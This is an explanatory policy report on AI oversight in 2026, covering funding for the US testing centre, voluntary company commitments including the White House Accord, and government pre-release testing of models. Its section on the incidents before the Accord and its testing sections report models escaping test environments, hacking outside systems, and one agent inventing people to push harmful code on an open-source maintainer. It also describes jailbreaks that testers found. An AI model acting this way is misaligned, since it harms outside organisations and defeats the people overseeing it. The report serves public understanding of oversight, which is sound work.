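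The House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Several members wanted more. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, proposed raising the limit to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, according to the committee's record of the meeting. A procedural rule prevented the increase by barring bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which Transformer reported was $20 million for CAISI.

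The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, nonetheless backed a higher limit in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop, and Obernolte put the need at close to $100 million a year. At the June meeting the committee also gave CAISI the job of assessing how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, but added no money.

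| Sum | Where it comes from | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $15 million | House spending bill for 2027 | Roughly the current work, minus the cost of the chip grants |
| $20 million a year | AI Security and Innovation Act (authorisation only) | Somewhat more of the current work |
| $26 million a year | IFP's "limited" estimate | Core tests of new American and foreign models, and basic standards |
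| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | Faster testing and more evaluations of Chinese models |
| $84 million a year | IFP's "equipped" estimate | Every task the action plan gives CAISI, with more frequent and thorough tests |
| $100 million a year | Draft Great American AI Act (authorisation only) | A larger centre that also licenses private auditors |

IFP's two estimates are the only ones in the table based on the cost of each task in a list. With $26 million, CAISI could test new models for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and none to join DARPA's interpretability research. With $84 million, it could do all three.

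The larger estimate is close to AISI's budget, but the similarity isn't independent confirmation, because IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. IFP also costed everything the action plan asks of CAISI, including work to make American standards dominant abroad. Congress could decide that some of these tasks are not worth the money and still pay for thorough testing.

### Whether more money would improve oversight

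The best argument for larger budgets comes from AISI's own research. In a July 2026 briefing, the institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI thinks people should always read an estimate of a model's hacking ability alongside the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A company or government that relies on a cheap test could underestimate a model's danger and release it as a result.

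This happens for two reasons. First, a model uses computing power at every step of a long task, and testers usually stop it when it reaches a spending limit. If it needed another ten hours to break into the network, the test records a failure. Second, a model may succeed only occasionally. If it has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, twenty attempts have an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Real attackers can keep trying, so a test with twenty attempts reflects the danger better than a test with one.

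AISI benefits if ministers believe that good tests are expensive, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the institute. It is also a reason to think that IFP's $84 million may be too low. IFP sets computing costs at 8 percent of spending on staff and overheads, or about $6 million a year to cover all tests of all models. Free access to companies' models would help if the companies didn't limit how long the tests could run.

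Developing a test can cost more than running it. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy cost around $2,000 in total, but AISI had spent months building the network. IFP likewise estimates $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. An institute given only free computing time would therefore still lack the people to design useful tests.

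Better tests improve oversight only if someone uses the results, and CAISI's results seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. A bigger budget might have made its report more accurate, but officials might still have ignored it. Transformer argues that even funding on AISI's scale might not give the centre the authority to do its job. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

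The Department of Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models because it had legal power over exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate Commerce office from CAISI, administers that power and would get $414.2 million in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. CAISI would not gain the same power if Congress gave it the same budget.

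Still, AISI has gained influence without any legal power over companies, partly thanks to its larger team. More money would probably help CAISI gain influence too, as long as the White House let it report its findings. But after asking Congress in April for $5 million so that CAISI could research and publish evaluations of frontier models, the administration restricted what the centre could publish in June, a decision it could reverse at almost no cost.

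## What companies have promised governments

Governments can get promises from AI developers faster than legislators can agree on a budget for testing AI models, and they have collected many since 2023. Nearly all of these promises mention testing and transparency, but some would be much harder to break than others.

### Six questions to ask of a promise

Anyone who wants to know what a voluntary commitment amounts to can ask six questions about it:

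1. Who makes the promise? A company that hasn't signed owes nothing, so it is worth checking who is missing.
2. To whom? The recipient is the one most likely to ask about it later, if it is still in office.
3. What will the company do, and for which models?
4. By when? Without a date, a company that has done nothing can always reply that it is still working on it.
5. What evidence counts? This could be a published document, an outsider's opinion or just the company's word.
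6. What follows a breach? There is no legal penalty, by definition, but a government could still name the company in public or remove it from a scheme.

Outsiders can examine a commitment only if they can read it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies accepted a voluntary framework for the US government to review frontier models, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

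Voluntary commitments are easy to confuse with laws and contracts. A law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, and courts enforce it. In a contract, each side usually gives something in return for what it gets, and either can sue if the other fails to deliver. The testing agreements that CAISI and AISI negotiate are closer to contracts than most of the promises in this section, because a company gives access to its models and gets expert testing in return.

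A technical standard describes how to do something in enough detail for an outsider to check the work. It becomes a promise only when a company commits to meeting it. A company's own safety policy says which tests it will run on its models and how it will respond to dangerous results. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023. Companies don't promise these policies to anyone in particular and can rewrite them whenever they like.

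Governments sometimes combine these forms. At a summit in Seoul, companies promised governments they would write safety policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. A second group made matching promises that September, consisting of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, which made 16 companies. They promised to:

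1. have people inside and outside the company red-team their models before release
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
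7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change

An outsider can look for the published reports and test the watermarks. It is much harder to tell whether a company has given research on bias enough priority. A company could also keep the eighth promise by doing what it already planned to do. The companies gave no dates for any of the eight promises.

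The scope of the promises changed between July and September. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it and without breaking its promise. These terms would have required almost nothing of the September group, because companies like Adobe and Salesforce weren't about to overtake GPT-4. The September promises instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced one, so a company that improved on its best model had to test the new one even if it was far behind OpenAI.

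The July wording has become stricter over time because it compares new models with the best ones of mid-2023, which even fairly small models now beat.

The companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Congress hasn't passed such regulation, so the promises formally remain in effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order didn't cancel them, because they weren't part of it. But the companies made them to the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration has little reason to check whether the companies are keeping them.

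### Codes in Canada and the G7

Canada's industry minister launched a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. It has separate measures for companies that develop AI systems and companies that put them into operation, grouped under six headings, including safety, fairness and human oversight. Some measures are demanding. For example, developers of systems for public use are supposed to have a third party audit them before release. American companies didn't promise the White House third-party audits until 2026, and then in a different form.

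The Canadian code's weakness is its list of signatories. More than 40 organisations had signed by spring 2025, but most use or sell AI, like the telecoms company Telus, or build fairly specialised systems. Cohere was the best-known developer of large language models among the early signatories. The government had meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill died in January 2025.

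The G7 countries published their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of talks that Japan had started in Hiroshima. It contains eleven actions, including testing models throughout their development and use, reporting on their limits, and investing in security. The seven governments wrote the code and called on developers to follow it, but no company signed it, so at first outsiders could not tell which companies considered themselves bound by it.

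The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, partly solved this problem in February 2025 with a reporting scheme. Participating companies fill in a long questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations had submitted answers by that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several large Japanese companies. The answers are better evidence than a press release because every company has to answer the same questions, so readers can compare them. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, so a company with poor practices that writes well could look better than a careful company that answers briefly.

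### Seoul, China and New Delhi

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the most precise of the earlier texts. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. They include Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as the main American developers.

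Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. If it couldn't keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model.

This last clause is unusual because it obliges a company to give something up. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The companies also kept the right to withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has a framework, but they need expertise to judge whether its thresholds are sensible, and access to its test results to check whether it has crossed one.

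In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by government ministries. Their promises included setting up safety teams, red-teaming their models, protecting data and being more open about how their systems work. Much of this resembles the White House and Seoul commitments. The main omission compared with Seoul is a promise to set thresholds and stop if a model crosses one. The signatories included developers that hadn't signed at Seoul, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies already have to follow Chinese rules on generative AI, so a promise to a body close to the government is probably more binding in practice than the word "voluntary" implies.

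At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Indian companies such as Sarvam, committed to sharing anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also committed to improving the testing of models across languages and cultures. Better testing in Hindi or Tamil would help safety, since safeguards can fail outside English. But neither commitment deals directly with cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape control, which were the main worries at Seoul.

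### The incidents before the Accord

Loss of control became a practical problem for the companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

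On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident.

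These failures happened while companies were testing models, but most earlier promises were about checking models before release. A company could have red-teamed every model it sold and still had a model escape the laboratory during testing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day of the *Times* report, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed the Accord with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. The one-page text, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", contains commitments only for the companies.

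The idea came from one of those companies. Zuckerberg started thinking about a pledge at a White House state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he pitched it at that dinner, which was for Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. The pledge may be so short because a week is very little time to write rules for the most advanced models.

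Amazon and Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments and signed at Seoul. Both train their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so the Accord has a sizeable gap without them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond anything in the Accord, so a wish for less oversight can't be the company's only reason for not signing.

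The companies promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in nearly the full wording:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
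- **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company makes the same check.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test tries to break into another company's server, the controls should detect and block the attempt. If they miss it, the internal team should have found the weakness earlier, perhaps by staging a fake escape. The outside auditor is there in case the internal team is careless or under pressure from managers who want to release the model. If managers ignore the auditor, the board committee can overrule them.

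Large companies already control their financial accounts in roughly this way. American law requires listed companies to have independent auditors and a board committee that oversees them. Financial auditors also need a licence, work from common accounting rules and publish an opinion that investors can read, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The Accord has the same layers but none of these safeguards. Two AI auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same controls, with no common rule for deciding which was right.

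The reports also go only to the board. The companies argue in the Accord that the layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but they don't promise to show the public or the government what the auditors find. The Accord doesn't define a frontier model, and it includes nothing like the Seoul promise to stop if a company can't make a model safe enough. Its word for fixing a problem, "remediated", could mean anything from shutting a model down to adding a filter the following month.

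Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. OpenAI, for example, has had a board safety committee since 2024. The most useful addition is applying the controls during training, because that covers a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. Auditing the controls also adds to red-teaming, because the auditor is supposed to find out whether the company would notice if a model did something dangerous.

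Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is largely right, because each company chooses its auditor and decides how much the auditor sees. A company that designed weak controls could also pass an audit of whether those controls were "operating as intended".

### The mention of future laws

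The signatories acknowledge that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", and say they are committed to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices as models improve.

People involved read the mention of laws differently. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", as Duball reported, and Amodei made the same point. David Sacks treated the Accord as if the work were finished, according to Basu. The wording suits both sides because it doesn't oblige anyone to support a bill or say when one would be needed.

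When the companies signed the Accord, a federal law based on it did not look close. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. If Congress returns to the subject, the Accord could make legislating easier, because six of the largest companies have already promised to undergo an audit and could hardly object to one in principle.

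### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force and agreed on five steps. Stan lists them from a White House statement.

By 31 December 2026, each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each company will:

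- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance

The board step is worded more weakly than the others. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee doesn't meet until March could say it had aimed for January. The auditors are also due a month before the standards. That order makes sense if the auditors help write the standards, but doing so would make them less independent when they judge whether a company meets them.

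Two promises in the December statement show how wording affects what outsiders can check. The first is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. On 1 January a journalist or official can ask each of the six companies for the auditor's name and the date of the contract, and a company that can't answer has broken its promise. The second is to announce a process for controls that monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". A journalist can check whether a company has made the announcement, but not whether the controls it describes are adequate. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the critical areas were undefined. Even if they were defined, each company would still decide how closely to monitor its models and what counts as unexpected.

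A precisely worded promise isn't necessarily valuable. A company could keep the exact promise by hiring a small firm on 31 December and showing it very little. The vague promise concerns the more important question of whether a model can get into someone else's computers. The companies could make it checkable by agreeing, for instance, to run a fixed set of escape tests on every new model and publish how many attempts their monitoring caught.

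The Accord still has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work or for the companies to have the full controls running. It also has no standard for what an auditor should examine or who qualifies as one. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each of the six companies might adopt a different set.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism in September, and the December agreement didn't add one. When a reporter raised the subject of misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but they would pursue criminals, not companies that were late in hiring an auditor. The Force can ask the companies about their progress. According to Faisal, these conversations will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for the Force but makes it easier for a slow company to escape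 notice among the others.

### The commitments compared

None of these texts sets a penalty for a breach, so the table covers the other five questions.

| Text | Who promises | To whom | Main promise | By when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies | Biden White House | Red-teaming, security, labels on AI content and public reports | No date | Companies' own reports |
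| Canada's code, September 2023 | More than 40 organisations, few of them frontier developers | Canadian government | Risk management, and outside audits of public systems | No date | Companies' own information |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Any developer that chooses to follow it | G7 governments | Eleven actions on testing, security and openness | No date for the actions | Published answers to the OECD, unaudited |
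| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Governments at the summit | A safety framework with thresholds, and no deployment if risks stay above them | February 2025 for the framework | The published framework |
| China's AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 companies at first | An industry body guided by ministries | Safety teams, red-teaming and data security | No date | Companies' own disclosures |
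| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | American and Indian developers | Indian government | Statistics on AI use, and testing in more languages | No date announced | Shared statistics and test results |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Trump White House | Internal controls, an internal team, outside audits and board oversight | First steps by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Reports to each company's board |

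## Government testing of models before release

Six companies promised in the Accord to hire outside auditors, but did not promise to show their models to the government. Officials can test unreleased models through separate agreements, which CAISI and AISI each negotiate with one company at a time.

### How a test works

A test before release usually has five steps:

1. The company and the institute sign an agreement. No law makes the company sign, and it can leave out a particular model.
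2. The company gives the testers access to the model, often including versions with reduced safeguards. It decides how much access to give and how long before the release.
3. The testers run their tests, which they choose themselves within the limits of that access.
4. The testers report their findings to the company and share them with other parts of their own government.
5. The company decides whether to fix what they found, delay the release, or go ahead unchanged.

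The institute controls the tests and the report. The company decides whether a test happens at all and whether the findings affect the release.

Testers want versions of a model with reduced safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and documents on how the safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and let testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, so that bans wouldn't interrupt their testing.

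OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages. Testers can therefore find faults faster than criminals could, but criminals would have struggled to find some of those faults.

Removing safeguards also makes testing riskier. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests in which AISI turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards.

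### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Under these agreements, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises their findings and links to the full technical report.

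The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the earlier ones now reflected the commerce secretary's directions and the AI action plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, sets out what each side intends to do and usually isn't enforceable in court.

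NIST gave only an outline of the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that companies had not released. Reports on only a few are public, so the total is poor evidence that CAISI's work changed anything.

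The announcement didn't mention Meta, which later signed the Accord. Four weeks after the announcement, Trump gave the main decisions about testing to agencies other than CAISI.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the White House order of 2 June 2026 gave three departments 60 days to design a new system for reviewing models: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Department of Commerce, through NIST, was only to be consulted, along with others. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

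The departments first had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't work out for itself whether its model is covered.

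The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

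The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. Axios reported that a May draft of the order called for access at least 90 days before public release. Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test, but building a new one can take months, so the government needs to have its tests ready before a model arrives.

The benchmark in the order measures only hacking ability. As worded, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at breaking into computers. CAISI can still test for that danger under its own agreements, which don't depend on the NSA's threshold.

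Another clause bars using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NSA can designate a model as covered, but the designation therefore doesn't allow anyone to block the model's release. The order doesn't change agencies' powers under other laws, including the power to impose export controls, which the Department of Commerce used on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

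The order does not penalise companies that stay out. They may still find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House presented it to companies on 4 August. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, so some details may be wrong or out of date.

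Sources cited by Axios said the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

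This definition is looser than the order's, which has the NSA measure a model against a threshold. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may make the definition more precise, but only for people allowed to see it.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, because an earlier version might behave quite differently from the one people would use. But a fault found a few days before launch is expensive to fix, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to fix it after release.

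The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and the Chinese developers of many leading open models have little reason to want them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. This is a good explanation for leaving out Chinese models but not American ones. Testing before release is especially useful for open models, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

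On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking Trump to publish the framework. The signatories include groups that rarely agree, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They argue that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards and structure. They also worry that a process known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones, and that Congress can't write good laws on frontier AI without seeing how the administration already reviews it.

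The same day, Axios reported that companies had been unable to scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting and were working largely from memory. The document contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sources said it was still unclear who would review the models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and lists as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

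### Britain's access to American models

Britain has the most to lose if it does. AISI tests models from companies based in another country, and has no classified benchmark or designation to back up its requests. It has still had unusually deep access. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again.

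People have described the American framework as closer to a single inspection near the end of development. OpenAI and Anthropic both found continuing access more useful than one-off evaluations, because testers need time to understand a system before they can find its subtler faults. AISI also tests for more than hacking and publishes more of its findings.

But AISI needs a company's consent to test each model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, according to a *Financial Times* report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

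Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Restricted access to Mythos 5.1 doesn't fully account for it because, as Ticong points out, AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 when that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. Possible reasons include pressure from Washington and Anthropic's caution after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests. A general American ban on sharing models with Britain is unlikely, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

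Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, nonetheless called the decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for Britain to rely on AISI for more than two years. One model is limited evidence for such broad conclusions, which would be much more convincing if OpenAI also stopped cooperating.

### What the tests have changed

People who defend voluntary testing often point to the faults that testers have found. There is plenty of public evidence of such findings and some good evidence that companies fix the faults, but hardly any that companies take the bigger step of delaying or cancelling a release because of them.

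CAISI's best-documented success was finding faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. In July 2025 CAISI found two security faults that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both faults within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the faults in the version OpenAI had already released, so this is evidence for government testing in general, not for testing before release.

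AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is better evidence for early testing. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect harmful content. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI doesn't specify which fixes it made before launching ChatGPT Agent in July or GPT-5 in August, but it probably made some before launch, since the testing took place in repeated rounds.

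CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and, in one case, restructured its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025. Both companies benefit if voluntary cooperation looks successful, so they had reason to choose their best examples. But the details are specific, and both NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the posts, which they are unlikely to have done if the posts were badly wrong.

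In 2026, AISI tested the final launch version of Anthropic's Fable 5 and developed a jailbreak for it, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Because Anthropic launched that same version, it can't have fixed the weakness beforehand. The test did find something that a cheaper method had missed, since a private bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting faults) had drawn 2,000 submissions without producing a jailbreak. Other outside testers also had some success, though Anthropic said nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request.

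| Test | Fault found | Fault fixed | Release changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two security faults | Yes, after release, within one business day | No |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports | Many, probably some before release | No public sign of it |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | Several, before and after release | Yes, including one redesign | No public sign of it |
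| AISI on Fable 5, June 2026 | At least one jailbreak | Not before launch | No |

A member of the House of Lords raised Fable 5 on 16 June 2026. According to the record of proceedings, the member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The member asked whether the government would now accept that voluntary cooperation was insufficient and give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

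The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch but didn't dispute the claim about weaknesses. The government had used the findings to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On the request for new powers, the minister replied only that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

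The minister's answer describes a real benefit. A government that knows a month early that a model is good at hacking can tell hospitals and banks to update their software, even if it can't influence the release. The minister also said many basic precautions work against the new models. But these precautions are of little use against a model that explains how to make a dangerous substance, because no software update protects people from that.

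Anthropic's decision to go ahead with the release wasn't necessarily reckless. Skilled testers with inside information can find some weakness in almost any model, so a rule against releasing models with known weaknesses would block nearly all releases. The decision should depend on how serious the weakness is and how hard it is to exploit. Under a voluntary agreement, the company that wants to sell the model makes that judgement, and AISI cannot overrule it.

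Some effects of testing may also appear only in the next model. Weeks after AISI reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, Anthropic measured severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent for its predecessor. Anthropic warned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour. Mythos 5.1 came out so soon after AISI's report that much of the improvement was probably already under way.

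The closest a test came to affecting a release was in July 2026, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new safeguards. CAISI had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But export controls had forced the model offline, so the test mattered because of a legal power that no testing agreement provides. OpenAI also limited its launch of GPT-5.6 that summer after a government request, and it didn't attribute the limit to any fault that testers had found.

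Companies may have postponed other releases after a bad result, and neither they nor the institutes would have to tell anyone. This secrecy makes the testing programme harder to defend as well as to criticise.

### How much to keep secret

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A published set of hacking tests would let developers train their models to do well or badly on them, and detailed results could help criminals. Companies would also share less if they expected their trade secrets to leak. Even the organisations that wrote to Trump accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

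These reasons apply much more to the tests and results than to the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official said only that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified, and didn't argue that publication would be dangerous. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing which office reviews a model or how a company can challenge a decision.

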